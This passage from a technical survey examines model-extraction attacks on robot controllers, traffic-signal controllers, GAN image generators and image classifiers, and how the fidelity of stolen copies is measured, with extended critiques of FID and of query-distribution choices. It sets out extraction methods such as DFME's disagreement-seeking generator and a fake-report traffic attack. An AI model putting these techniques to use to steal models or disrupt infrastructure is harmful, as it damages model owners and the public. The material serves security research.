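These distributions range from a rough summary of the victim's states to the victim's actual state distribution. Zhuang concludes that once the distribution leaks, even as a diagonal Gaussian, an attacker can steal the controller with ordinary supervised learning. This suggests that the KL score's omission of correlations and shapes matters less when predicting return than when claiming that an attacker has recovered the distribution. It also means that a robot's owner should treat a list of typical sensor ranges as sensitive.

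Real states have the lowest possible divergence, but they are not necessarily the best queries for making a copy. A copy's small mistakes take the robot into situations the victim rarely encounters, where further mistakes can build up. An attacker who queries a slightly wider region also gets some of the victim's answers for those situations.

Zhuang attributes another mismatch between the two scores to this build-up of errors. In the main experiments, the copy has essentially the same network design as the victim, but a real attacker might not know that design. When Zhuang tried other designs, the return became more variable, though the divergence mostly stayed about the same. The divergence describes the questions the attacker asked, and two networks trained on the same answers can still differ in the small errors that eventually make a robot fall over.

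### Equal reward, different actions

Return ratio doesn't show whether two controllers earn their reward through the same actions, so *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* also compares the actions themselves. It gives two controllers the same states, samples 100 actions from each controller in each state, and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of action frequencies.

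The paper compares the victim's action frequencies in each state with those of a second sample of the victim's own actions, those of the copy, and those of a *shadow model*, trained from scratch with the same algorithm but without imitating the victim. The copy's frequencies were close to the victim's in almost every state. The shadow model's could be very different, even though the paper includes only shadow models whose reward exceeds a set threshold. An evaluator who looked only at reward might therefore mistake a shadow model for a successful copy.

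The paper's attackers also use reward while making the copy. They repeat the imitation until a copy matches the victim's reward, so a score of 100% is where the procedure stops. In the run the paper plots, the first attempt fell short and the second succeeded. When the attackers used the PPO algorithm to imitate a victim trained with a different one, ACER, no attempt reached the victim's reward. An attacker without access to the environment, like the one in Stealthy Imitation, could not select copies this way.

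The PPO copy met the threshold of 0.05 in 97% of states, but that threshold is less strict than it sounds. The paper's formula leaves out the factors of one half, so 0.05 is roughly the divergence between a controller that pushes the Cart-Pole cart left 50% of the time and one that pushes it left 72% of the time. The actual differences may have been much smaller, but the threshold alone doesn't show that.

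In the remaining 3% of states, a different push is harmless if the pole is upright, but if the pole is about to fall, the copy could fail where the victim recovers. The selected copies' high reward makes this unlikely in Cart-Pole, but in a task like PandaSlide, a similar percentage could include every step that decides success. Reporting action similarity and return together makes such failures easier to detect than reporting either alone.

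The meaning of the divergence also depends on the type of controller. A victim trained with the DQN algorithm always picks the same action in a given state, so in each state its divergence from another such controller is either zero or the maximum. Comparing the two then amounts to counting how often they agree, which is ordinary fidelity. Average action error is a better measure for continuous motor commands, because counting agreement would treat commands of 0.50 and 0.51 as just as different as −1 and 1.

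Another experiment in the same paper shows that such comparisons can miss differences in behaviour when the states come from normal operation. The researchers trained victims with a *watermark*, a secret behaviour meant to prove ownership later. The victims learned a prescribed sequence of actions for five states that never occur in the normal task. The copies earned the same reward as the victims in the normal environment but behaved very differently in the watermark states. That difference might help a thief, but an evaluator testing for functional equivalence would have to count it as a failure.

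### Action error over the whole state space

One response is to test the copy everywhere, including states the victim never visits. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, set the attacker this goal:

$$\max_{s\in S}\|g(s)-f(s)\|_2\le\psi$$

Here f(s) and g(s) are the actions of the victim and the copy in state s, S is the set of all possible states, and ψ is the largest error the attacker will accept. If the inequality holds, the average action error is at most ψ under any state distribution, so the attacker no longer needs to know which states the victim visits.

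The attacker uses different information from Zhuang's attacker. It knows approximately how the system moves and what reward the victim's designers used for training. From these it calculates many candidate controllers that training could have produced. It then watches the victim for 150 steps and discards every candidate whose action ever differs from the victim's by more than the threshold ψ.

The experimenters estimated the maximum error by sampling states uniformly across the state space. For a pendulum, the attacker started with 2,047 candidates and a limit of 0.04. An average of 4.24 candidates survived over 25 runs. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the best survivor had a maximum error of 0.037. For a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the attacker started with 9,136 candidates and a limit of 0.55, and the best survivor had a maximum error of 0.463.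 In the usual version of the car task, commands run from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.463 is almost a quarter of the range.

One run with the car shows how testing only on visited states can make a copy look better than it is. Three candidates stayed within the limit at every step the attacker observed, but one exceeded it elsewhere in the state space. The attacker could not have identified it from those observations. The theory guarantees that at least one surviving candidate is good everywhere, but it doesn't identify which one.

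Testing everywhere also has drawbacks. Sajid and colleagues report no return for their copies, so it is unclear whether the copied car controller, with an error of up to 0.463, still gets the car out of the valley. A copy with noticeable errors may work well in a stable system, but a small error at the wrong moment can end the run in an unstable one. A usable copy would also fail the test if it had a large error in a state that can never occur.

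Uniform sampling also gets much harder with more sensors. The car's state is just a position and a speed, so a few thousand samples cover the possibilities well. Suppose a robot has 17 readings and each normally stays within the middle half of its range. Only one uniform sample in 131,072 would have every reading in its normal range, so a million samples would include about eight such states. The largest error in the sample would mostly reflect unrealistic postures, and it could easily be smaller than the true maximum. For robots like Walker2D, it makes more sense to report separate errors for visited states and for a wider set of states.

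### What the copy is for

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 use copies for different purposes, which changes how closely the copies must match the original. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, October 2026) simulates an intersection in Cologne where a trained controller sets the traffic lights using reported queue lengths and waiting times. The attacker trains a copy of the controller to work out which false reports would disrupt traffic most.

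A copy that received reports from all four roads chose the same lights as the victim 99% of the time, compared with 79% for a copy that received reports only from the attacker's own road. Yet the two were about equally useful to the attacker. With up to ten invented cars per lane, average waiting time rose from 5.3 seconds to 16.7 with the first copy and 15.4 with the second. With twenty cars, it rose to 26.7 and 27.2 seconds, respectively.

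This experiment is a poor test of how good a copy has to be, because the task doesn't require one, so the results don't show that fidelity is unimportant in general. The attacker can only exaggerate the queue on one road, and an attack that always reported the longest possible queue, without using a copy, raised waiting times to 17.5 and 28.4 seconds. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge this, and they see the copy's remaining use mainly in choosing between disrupting traffic and winning green lights for the attacker's own road.

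Reproducing rare failures takes much more. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains copies of two self-driving planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, to help find scenes in which the originals would crash. The evaluation is unusually informative, although the copies are not made for theft. On 5,119 recorded traffic scenes, SparseDrive's copy planned paths that were on average 0.62 metres from the original's, about the same as the original's distance from the path the human driver took. The original's planned paths led to a collision in 1.60% of scenes, and the copy's in 1.52%.

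Despite these similar averages, the copy and the original often collided in different scenes. The original collided in about 82 scenes and the copy in about 78, but only about 47 scenes were common to both. The copy therefore collided in 57% of the scenes where the original did. For DiffusionDrive the figure was 54%. This is far better than chance, which would give an overlap of one or two scenes. It may be good enough for generating test cases, but it would not be good enough for certifying that the original is safe in a particular scene. Comparing only the collision rates would have missed this mismatch, much as comparing only rewards can miss differences in actions.

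Even a perfect comparison of action probabilities can miss some differences between a copy and its victim. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) hides an owner's mark in the random noise from which a robot model generates its actions. The marked noise follows exactly the same distribution as ordinary noise, and only someone with a secret key can recognise it, so a copy could reproduce the model's action probabilities exactly without carrying the mark. When the researchers trained copies on the marked models' actions, the detector scored 0.504 and 0.508, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cruder mark, which pushed actions in a repeatable direction depending on the robot's state, scored between 0.74 and 0.87 after copying, because it changes the actions in a way a copy can learn.

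## Image generators: distance to the model or to its training set

Choosing inputs is easier when copying an image generator than when copying a robot controller, because the generator takes random numbers and returns images that already follow the distribution the attacker wants to learn. Hu and Pang made close copies with 50,000 queries, whereas the attacks on robots took millions. Their copies were about equally good when they drew the random numbers from a uniform distribution instead of the correct normal one. Scoring the copies is difficult because an evaluator can compare their images with the victim's images or with the victim's training photographs, and the two comparisons can rank copies differently.

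The victims are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers into an image. The *discriminator* looks at a mixture of generated images and training photographs and estimates how likely each one is to be real. During training, the discriminator gets better at spotting generated images while the generator gets better at producing images that pass as real. Write p_r for the density of the training distribution and p_g for that of the generator's output. The best possible discriminator is then

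$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x)+p_g(x)}$$

In theory, GAN training ends when the generator's distribution p_g equals the real data distribution p_r and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. Real GANs don't reach this point. Owners usually discard the discriminator after training.

Hu and Pang attacked two GAN designs, PGGAN and the weaker SNGAN. They trained each on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces, and on 126,277 photographs of churches, all shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The attacker collected 50,000 images from the victim GAN and trained a new GAN on them.

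### Two distances

Each copy gets two FID scores, one against the victim model's images and one against the victim's training set. Compared with its preprint, Hu and Pang's *Stealing Machine Learning Models* (2021) switches which score is called "accuracy" and which is called "fidelity", so "distance to the generator" and "distance to the training set" are clearer names.

| Images | Victim | Copy | Victim to training set | Copy to generator | Copy to training set |
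|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | PGGAN | PGGAN | 3.40 | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| Faces | PGGAN | SNGAN | 3.40 | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| Faces | SNGAN | PGGAN | 7.60 | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| Faces | SNGAN | SNGAN | 7.60 | 5.34 | 17.32 |
| Churches | PGGAN | PGGAN | 5.88 | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| Churches | PGGAN | SNGAN | 5.88 | 6.11 | 14.05 |
| Churches | SNGAN | PGGAN | 12.72 | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| Churches | SNGAN | SNGAN | 12.72 | 8.76 | 30.04 |

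Every copy was further from the training set than its victim was. In the second and third rows, the ranking of the copies reverses depending on the reference. The PGGAN copy of the SNGAN face generator is much closer to its victim than the SNGAN copy of the PGGAN generator is (1.39 against 4.49), but it is slightly further from the real faces (9.57 against 9.29) because its victim was the worse of the two original models.

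The table also suggests that copies exaggerate their victims' errors. FID is a squared distance, so if the copy's errors were unrelated to the victim's, the FID between the copy and the training set would roughly equal the FID between the copy and the victim plus the FID between the victim and the training set. In seven of the eight rows, it is larger than that sum. In the last row, for example, the sum is 21.5 and the measured FID is 30.0.

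Suppose 10% of the training photographs show a hat, compared with 8% of the victim's images and 7% of the images from a copy trained on the victim's output. The victim is 2 points from the training set and the copy is 1 point further away, so the copy is 3 points from the training set. The square of that total error is 9, but the squares of the two separate errors add up to only 5.

Hu and Pang found direct evidence of this. They sorted the training photographs into 30 clusters by their Inception features and counted how often each model's images fell into each cluster. The PGGAN face generator produced too many images of the common kinds and too few of the rare kinds, and its copies exaggerated both errors. The JS divergence from the training set's cluster frequencies was 0.004 for the victim, 0.009 for the PGGAN copy and 0.016 for the SNGAN copy.

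### Why more queries stop helping

In a small artificial example, Hu and Pang trained a GAN on points from 25 small clusters in a plane, and called a generated point "high-quality" if it lay within four standard deviations of a cluster's centre. About 99.97% of real points would pass this test. Of the generator's points, 94.36% passed in a sample of 5,000, and 94.15% in a sample of 50,000. An attacker who sends more queries therefore learns the generator's distribution more precisely, including its errors, but gets about the same proportion of bad points.

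The victim's own distance to its training set also limits the attack on faces. The PGGAN face generator is at distance 3.40 from its training set, so a perfect copy would be at distance 0 from the generator and 3.40 from the training set. With 50,000, 70,000 and 90,000 queries, the copy's distance to the training set was 4.93, 4.65 and 4.44. The first extra 20,000 queries reduced the distance by 0.28 and the next 20,000 by 0.21, and no number of queries could be expected to bring it much below 3.40.

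This limit matters little if the victim model is good. An SNGAN trained on 90,000 of the PGGAN victim's images scored 7.38 against the real faces, slightly better than the 7.60 of an SNGAN trained on all 202,599 photographs. The difference may be due to chance, but Hu and Pang argue that a generator's output is easier to learn than real photographs. Someone who only wants a working face generator may do as well by copying a strong model as by having its training set.

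### Attackers with inside information

To get closer to the real data, the attacker needs information that the generator's images don't contain. In the *partial-data* setting, which appears only in the preprint, the attacker also has some of the victim's training photographs. The attacker trains a copy on 50,000 generated images, then adds the photographs and continues training. The table gives the distance to the training set for copies of the PGGAN face generator, with query-only attacks for comparison.

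| Copy's training data | Total images | PGGAN copy | SNGAN copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 generated | 50,000 | 4.93 | 9.29 |
| 70,000 generated | 70,000 | 4.65 | 8.38 |
| 50,000 generated, 10% of photographs | about 70,000 | 4.54 | 8.16 |
| 90,000 generated | 90,000 | 4.44 | 7.38 |
| 50,000 generated, 20% of photographs | about 91,000 | 4.15 | 7.02 |
| 50,000 generated, 30% of photographs | about 111,000 | 3.78 | 6.59 |

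Real photographs helped more than the same number of extra generated images, but with 20,000 images the difference for the PGGAN copy was only 0.11. The photographs helped much more when the victim model was poor. For the SNGAN copy of the SNGAN face generator, 10% of the photographs cut the distance from 17.32 to 11.04, and 30% cut it to 7.89, close to the victim's own distance of 7.60. It would be useful to compare these copies with a GAN trained only on the leaked photographs, because an attacker with 60,000 real faces may not need the victim.

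In the *white-box* setting, the attacker has 10% of the photographs and the victim's discriminator. Rearranging the formula for the ideal discriminator gives

$$\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\frac{p_r(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

The attacker can use the discriminator to estimate how underrepresented an image is in the generator's output. The attacker keeps or rejects generated images based on that estimate, so that the remaining 50,000 follow the training distribution more closely. In the 25-cluster example, this selection raised the share of high-quality points from 94.15% to 95.64%. The attacker trains on the selected images and then adds the photographs.

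Hu and Pang show the white-box FIDs only in a bar chart and describe them as generally better than those in the partial-data setting. They give exact values for the JS divergence between each copy's cluster frequencies and the training set's, and on this measure white-box access was not always better. For faces, the divergence was 0.0091 with queries alone, 0.0082 with partial data and 0.0075 with white-box access. For churches, the values were 0.0191, 0.0170 and 0.0187, so the white-box attacker, who had the discriminator, did worse than the partial-data attacker, who did not. No copy matched the training set's cluster frequencies as closely as its victim did. The published version omits the partial-data setting, so it lacks this comparison.

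### A copy as a starting point

Some attackers copy a generator so that they can adapt it to a different kind of image. Hu and Pang also copied StyleGAN, a stronger generator trained on over 3 million photographs of bedrooms. After 50,000 queries, the copy's FID was 4.12 against the generator's images and 6.97 against the training set. They then continued training the copy on 168,103 photographs of classrooms. Its FID against real classrooms was 16.47, compared with 20.34 for the same design trained from scratch. With 50,000 photographs of kitchens, the adapted copy had an FID of 7.59, compared with 8.83 for one trained from scratch.

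Both results show that the stolen model was useful, but they don't show how close a copy has to be to be useful, because Hu and Pang tried only one. A less accurate copy, or a GAN trained on ordinary bedroom photographs, might have been just as good a starting point. Testing several copies at different distances from StyleGAN would show whether either distance predicts this kind of usefulness.

### What FID leaves out

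All of these conclusions depend on FID, which researchers have criticised heavily since Hu and Pang's study. Some of the criticism concerns the Inception network, which learned its features by sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. FID can register only differences that show up in those features. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) mapped which parts of a picture influenced the score and found that the important regions in portraits were typically outside the face. Their portraits came from a different collection, but the finding raises the concern that a copy could score well on CelebA by getting the backgrounds right even if the faces were wrong.

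Stein and colleagues also asked more than 1,000 people to tell real images from those of 41 generators. On three of four datasets, the images people most often mistook for real came from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. FID, however, often ranked GANs higher. When the researchers kept the Fréchet formula but took the features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, the scores agreed much better with people's judgments. Changing the formula while keeping the features hardly affected the rankings.

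Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, also object to the formula because it assumes the features are normally distributed. They ran three tests of normality on the features of 30,000 photographs, and all three decisively rejected it. They also built an example in which four clusters of points move steadily apart while the overall mean and covariance stay fixed, so the Fréchet formula keeps giving zero even as the distributions become very different. The KL scores for robots can miss the same kind of difference.

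Chen (2026) demonstrated this in *What FID Hides* by adjusting 512 noise images until the mean and covariance of their features were close to those of a set of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by a fresh set of real photographs. The test favours the noise somewhat, because Chen fitted the noise to the reference set, while the fresh photographs differ from that set by chance. Ordinary GAN training is unlikely to produce such images, but the risk is greater when a model is trained to minimise FID itself, as in recent work. Such training can improve the score quickly on the features it uses and much more slowly on others, which *AdvFD* (2026) calls *Fréchet hacking*.

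FID can also contradict human judgments of image quality. Jayasumana's team compared a text-to-image model with a version they had stopped early to make its images worse. Raters preferred the full model in 92.5% of comparisons and the early-stopped one in 6.9%, but the early-stopped version had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40. According to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), such contradictions arise when people read the score as a measure of individual image quality. The problem matters more for the distance to the training set than for the distance to the generator. A copy with visibly worse images could score as closer to the training photographs, whereas a faithful copy of the generator should reproduce its flaws anyway.

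### How many images the score needs

FID is also biased upwards in small samples, because two random samples from the same source never have exactly the same mean and covariance. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the size of the bias depends on the generator, so a worse model can score better because its bias is smaller. They estimate the score at several sample sizes and extrapolate to infinitely many images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that FID has no unbiased estimator, so no formula can remove the bias at a fixed sample size.

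The bias may account for much of Hu and Pang's best result. In one of Chen's experiments, the FID between two sets of real images was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. The score fell roughly in proportion to the number of images, so the baseline for two sets of 50,000 would be about 1. Hu and Pang used 50,000 generated images, and their closest copy was at a distance of 1.02 from the victim generator. Chen's images were of varied objects, and the baseline for faces is probably lower because they are more alike. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether 1.02 is a small real difference or mostly sampling noise. Hu and Pang could have measured it by comparing two batches of the victim's own images.

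Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Software packages shrink images in different ways, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes how such details can greatly change FID.

### Different failures, same score

A single distance cannot show what is wrong with a copy. *CADMA* (2026) criticizes FID and one of its main replacements for combining image quality and variety in one number. FID is also symmetric, so, as Chen points out, it doesn't distinguish a copy with too little variety from one with too much. Hu and Pang's cluster frequencies are more informative than their FIDs, because the frequencies show that the copies underrepresent rare kinds of image.

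How much a score reflects variety also depends on the reference photographs. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran one generator with 15 to 50 denoising steps and compared its images with six sets of photographs. The pictures generally improved with more steps. FID also improved when the reference was a set of faces, but it got worse for three sets of more varied photographs. On CelebA-HQ, a version of the faces that Hu and Pang used, FID correlated strongly with *precision*, a measure of how realistic the images are (R² = 0.95), but not with *recall*, a measure of how much of the real variety the generator covers (R² = 0.001). These figures come from eight settings of one generator, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere. Still, an attacker who wants to recover a distribution of faces cares about coverage, and a good FID on faces may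 be weak evidence of it.

FID doesn't detect memorisation either. An attacker could store the 50,000 images from the victim and replay them at random. This "copy" would get about the best possible FID against the generator, although it could never produce a new image. Stein and colleagues found that automatic tests for memorisation were unreliable, and recommend searching for generated images that nearly match a training image. For a stolen model, the evaluator would look for near matches between its output and the images the attacker collected.

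### Replacements

Most proposed replacements change the features, the formula or both:

- *FD-DINOv2*, which Stein and colleagues recommend, applies the Fréchet formula to DINOv2 features.
- *CMMD*, from Jayasumana and colleagues, applies maximum mean discrepancy to features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. It makes no assumption of normality, and it gave consistent values with small samples, where FID needed more than 20,000 images.
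- *MIND* (2026) projects the features onto many random directions, computes the squared optimal transport distance along each and averages the results. With enough directions, it is zero only if the two feature distributions are equal.
- Chen's *ZID* adds a significance test and reports, where it can, whether the generated images vary too little or too much.

Each of these still depends on a feature network, so an evaluator should choose one that played no part in training the victim or the copy. For example, *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests an image generator that works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so CMMD is a more independent measure than FD-DINOv2. On one set of prompts, the paper's new method ranked first for that generator by FD-DINOv2 but behind two alternatives by CMMD. Using several networks is safer. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual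 Generation* (2026) reports that recent generators have better FIDs than real validation photographs but remain far behind the photographs on an average over six feature spaces.

### Imitating text-to-image models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as targets worth copying, but the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) found a lack of research on how well anyone can copy them. Work such as *MGE* (2026) extracts individual training images from diffusion models rather than copying the models themselves.

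Developers openly imitate closed image generators. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), another survey, describes training on their outputs as an approach that has quickly become dominant. *ShareGPT-4o-Image* (2025) used 91,000 images collected from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train an open model, Janus-4o. It presents Janus-4o as a large improvement over Janus-Pro, the model on which it was built. That improvement shows the imitation was useful, but it doesn't measure how close Janus-4o came to GPT-4o.

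FID alone couldn't measure that either, because these models generate images from written prompts. FID compares two sets of images without accounting for which prompt produced each image, so a copy that produced all of the victim's images for the wrong prompts would get a perfect score. An evaluator would have to compare the two models' images prompt by prompt, and the choice of prompts would affect the result, much as the choice of states does for robots.

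The training photographs are also a poor reference for this kind of imitation. Although real photographs are plentiful, *Echo-4o* (2025) trained an open model on 180,000 GPT-4o images, partly because generated images can fill gaps in what real photographs cover. A copy that successfully learned from the victim what the photographs lack could therefore end up farther from them.

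## Image classifiers copied with data unlike the training data

Unlike an image generator, a classifier returns only labels or probabilities, so the attacker has to find images to send. Images like those in the victim's training set are the obvious choice, but an attacker targeting a medical or industrial classifier may not have any. Experiments on whether the queries must resemble the training data seem to contradict each other. Some researchers have made good copies using images that show nothing recognizable, while others have found that little matters except having the right data.

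Most of these experiments use small public image collections. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, including 50,000 for training. CIFAR-100 covers 100 other classes, with photographs from the same source. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST contains images of clothing. All except CIFAR-100 have ten classes, so random guessing scores about 10%.

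### Swapping the query images

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of images affects a copy's accuracy before they proposed their own attack. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier and an SVHN classifier using up to 50,000 different images from each of several collections, and tried random pixels as a control. The table gives each copy's accuracy on the victim's task.

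| Images sent as queries | Copy of CIFAR-10 victim (95.5%) | Copy of SVHN victim (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | – |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, five of the ten digits | – | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random pixels | 10.0% | 84.1% |

For the CIFAR-10 victim, the copy's accuracy dropped steeply as the queries looked less like the training photographs, and a copy trained on random pixels learned nothing. The SVHN victim was far easier to copy. Photographs of animals and vehicles worked about as well as house numbers, and even random pixels produced a copy with 84.1% accuracy. Truong and colleagues suggest that reading digits is a simpler task that a network can learn even from random inputs.

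The queries also don't need to show the objects the classifier was trained to recognise. CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10, yet its photographs produced nearly as good a copy as the training images did. Leaving out half of the digits made almost no difference to the SVHN copy. Using small colour photographs of everyday things seems to be what matters for CIFAR-10.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't measure how far apart two distributions are. They therefore blended each training image with an unrelated one, pixel by pixel, and found that accuracy fell as the unrelated share grew. That share doesn't measure the distance between collections either, because blending produces images that neither collection contains. An equal blend of a truck and a house number, for example, looks like a double exposure. Computing the FID or the maximum mean discrepancy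 between each set of queries and the training set would have put all the sources on one scale.

### Copying a clothing classifier with digits

Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, copied a classifier of clothing images by sending it MNIST digits. The copy labelled 66.7% of FashionMNIST test images correctly, although it had not been trained on any images of clothing. They don't give the victim's accuracy for this run, but the other clothing classifiers in the paper scored between 88.0% and 91.1%, so the copy was probably more than 20 points less accurate than the victim.

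A copy can learn about clothes from images of digits partly because the victim returns probabilities. Suppose the victim assigns a handwritten 1 probabilities of 60% for trousers, 30% for dress and almost 0% for bag. The copy learns from these that tall, narrow shapes are more likely to be trousers and less likely to be bags, even though the image shows neither.

An experiment with missing classes supports this explanation. The attacker had images of every kind of clothing except ankle boots, and the researchers also removed any image that the victim rated more than 10% likely to be an ankle boot. The copy still recognised 86.0% of the ankle boots in the test set. If the victim had returned only labels, none of them would have been "ankle boot", and the copy could not have learned the class. But when the attacker had only images of shirts and bags, filtered in the same way, the copy recognised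 just 16.9% of images from the other eight classes.

White noise gave much less consistent results. Zhang and colleagues tried three network designs for both victim and copy, and the copies' accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 62.6% across the nine pairings. The queries always came from the same distribution, so no measure of their distance from the training data could explain this range. The copy's design explains part of it, since the best copy of each victim shared its design. The figures are the best test accuracies the researchers observed, and a real attacker could not select copies that way.

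### Queries designed to cause disagreement

Truong and colleagues' own attack, DFME, needs no existing images. A generator network turns random numbers z into an image, and the attacker sends that image to the victim. The copy g then trains to match the victim f, while the generator G trains to find images on which they differ:

$$\min_g\ \max_G\ E_z\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f_i(G(z))-g_i(G(z))\right|\right]$$

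Here K is the number of classes, and fᵢ and gᵢ are the raw scores that the two models give class i before converting them into probabilities. The attacker derives the victim's raw scores from its probabilities.

The formula does not reward realistic images. When the copy learns to match the victim on one kind of image, the generator starts producing another, so the query distribution keeps changing. Truong and colleagues show four images from near the end of the CIFAR-10 attack and see no similarity to the training photographs. Four images are weak evidence about a distribution of millions of images, and the researchers could easily have computed the FID from queries they had already made.

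The attacker can't see inside the victim, so to find which changes to an image would increase the disagreement, it changes the image slightly in a random direction, queries the victim again and checks whether the disagreement grew. At the paper's settings, the attacker uses two of every seven queries to steer the generator this way and the other five to train the copy.

The SVHN copy reached 95.2% accuracy with 2 million queries, or 0.99 times the victim's accuracy. The CIFAR-10 copy needed 20 million queries to reach 88.1%, or 0.92 times the victim's, and another 10 million added only 1.8 points. When the researchers instead measured disagreement between the two models by the KL divergence between their probabilities, the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy fell to 76.7%. They attribute this to the KL divergence flattening out as the copy approaches the victim, which gives the generator too little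 guidance.

These results show that good copies don't require realistic queries, but not that an attacker on these tasks would want to use generated images. In the earlier comparison, 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs produced a better copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier than 30 million generated images did (93.5% against 89.9%). Truong and colleagues were interested in victims trained on rare data, for which no such collection exists, and a test on one of those victims would have been more convincing.

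### A budget the size of the training set

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines what attackers can achieve with far fewer queries. Attackers in published work differ in how much real data they have, what other images they use and how they choose among them, so it is hard to tell why one attack does better than another. Shafran's team therefore fixed the number of queries at the size of the victim's training set. They gave the attacker a chosen share of the real training images and filled the remaining queries from another source, such as random pixels, SVHN or CIFAR-100. They made an exception for DFME, which needs many more queries, and allowed it 20 million.

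An attacker with only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images got a copy with 79.2% accuracy, against the victim's 95.5%. Using the remaining 45,000 queries on random pixels raised this only to 82.6%. With half of the training images, the copy reached 92.1%, and extra queries from other sources added at most 1.4%. The researchers found the same pattern in a language task. On three other image tasks, they tried a strategy that learns which outside photographs to send, and these photographs again helped less as the share of real training data grew.

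Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to real data matters more than the attacker's strategy for choosing queries. This fits attackers who have a fair amount of real data, but the source of the other images made a large difference when the attacker had only 1% of the training set, or 500 images. The copy then reached 47.2% with random pixels and 75.3% with house numbers. Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-100 copy, made with the same budget and no CIFAR-10 images, beat the copy made from half of the training set alone. The term "out-of-distribution" covers both CIFAR-100 and random pixels, although CIFAR-100 is nearly as useful to the attacker as the training data.

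To explain why unrelated queries can help, Shafran's team use the example of a classifier that separates two classes of real data with a straight line. If the line continues unchanged beyond the region where real data lie, the attacker can work out its slope from points anywhere. If the boundary changes direction outside that region, an attacker who doesn't know where the region ends has to estimate every segment. That takes five numbers if there is one extra segment on each side, and nine if there are two.

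They then built victims that behave like the second kind. These victims give their true answer when they are confident and a consistent but false one otherwise. Unrelated queries became much less useful, and sometimes made the copy worse than one trained on the real images alone. The false answers also reduced the victim's own accuracy, from 95.5% to 84.1% at one strict setting. The value of unusual queries therefore depends on how the victim behaves far from its training data, which a distance between two sets of images does not measure.

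Confidence is also an unreliable way to decide which images count as in-distribution. In one test, Shafran and colleagues treated an image as in-distribution if the CIFAR-10 victim classified it with more than 90% confidence, and 59% of random-pixel images met that threshold. After a standard adjustment that makes the victim's probabilities less extreme, only 0.00001% did.

### When the victim only supplies labels

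An attacker who has plenty of real images may gain little from the victim. Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the same real images using either the victim's probabilities, the victim's labels or the true labels. The copies learned at about the same speed and reached nearly the same accuracy. The victim's probabilities helped somewhat, but only when the attacker had little real data. The researchers conclude that the victim is mainly a *labelling oracle*, a source of labels that the attacker could buy elsewhere.

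They compare the costs using CIFAR-10. At Amazon's rate of 4 cents per image, labelling all 60,000 images would cost $2,400. A DFME attack with 20 million queries would cost less only if each query cost less than $0.00012, while an attacker who sends only 3,000 real images could pay up to 80 cents per query before spending $2,400. The 80-cent figure is too generous to the attacker because the copy would be much weaker than a model trained on the full labelled dataset. Even 5,000 real images gave a copy with only 79.2% accuracy, and 3,000 would presumably do worse.

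The argument also applies only to attackers who want accuracy rather than fidelity, since true labels contain no information about the victim's mistakes. Labels for medical images can also be expensive, as Shafran and colleagues acknowledge, so a victim that supplies them cheaply would be worth querying.

### How many queries each attack needs

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using 100,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The copy reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with the victim's 95.0%. They chose more of the photographs from ImageNet classes whose names were close in meaning to the victim's class names, but this added only 0.37 points over choosing photographs at random.

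The findings conflict much less once the number of queries is considered. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest comparing that number with the size of the victim's training set, as the last column of this table does for CIFAR-10.

| Queries | Source of result | Copy's accuracy | Number of queries | Queries per training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the training set | Shafran and colleagues | 92.1% | 25,000 | 0.5 |
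| CIFAR-100 photographs | Truong and colleagues | 93.5% | 50,000 | 1 |
| House numbers | Truong and colleagues | 66.6% | 50,000 | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | Zhu and colleagues | 94.4% | 100,000 | 2 |
| Images generated by DFME | Truong and colleagues | 88.1% | 20 million | 400 |

When an attacker makes about one query per training image, the result depends largely on the kind of image used. An attacker who makes hundreds of queries per training image can do without suitable images, provided that the queries adapt to what the copy still gets wrong. Truong's and Shafran's findings are compatible because they describe attackers who make very different numbers of queries.

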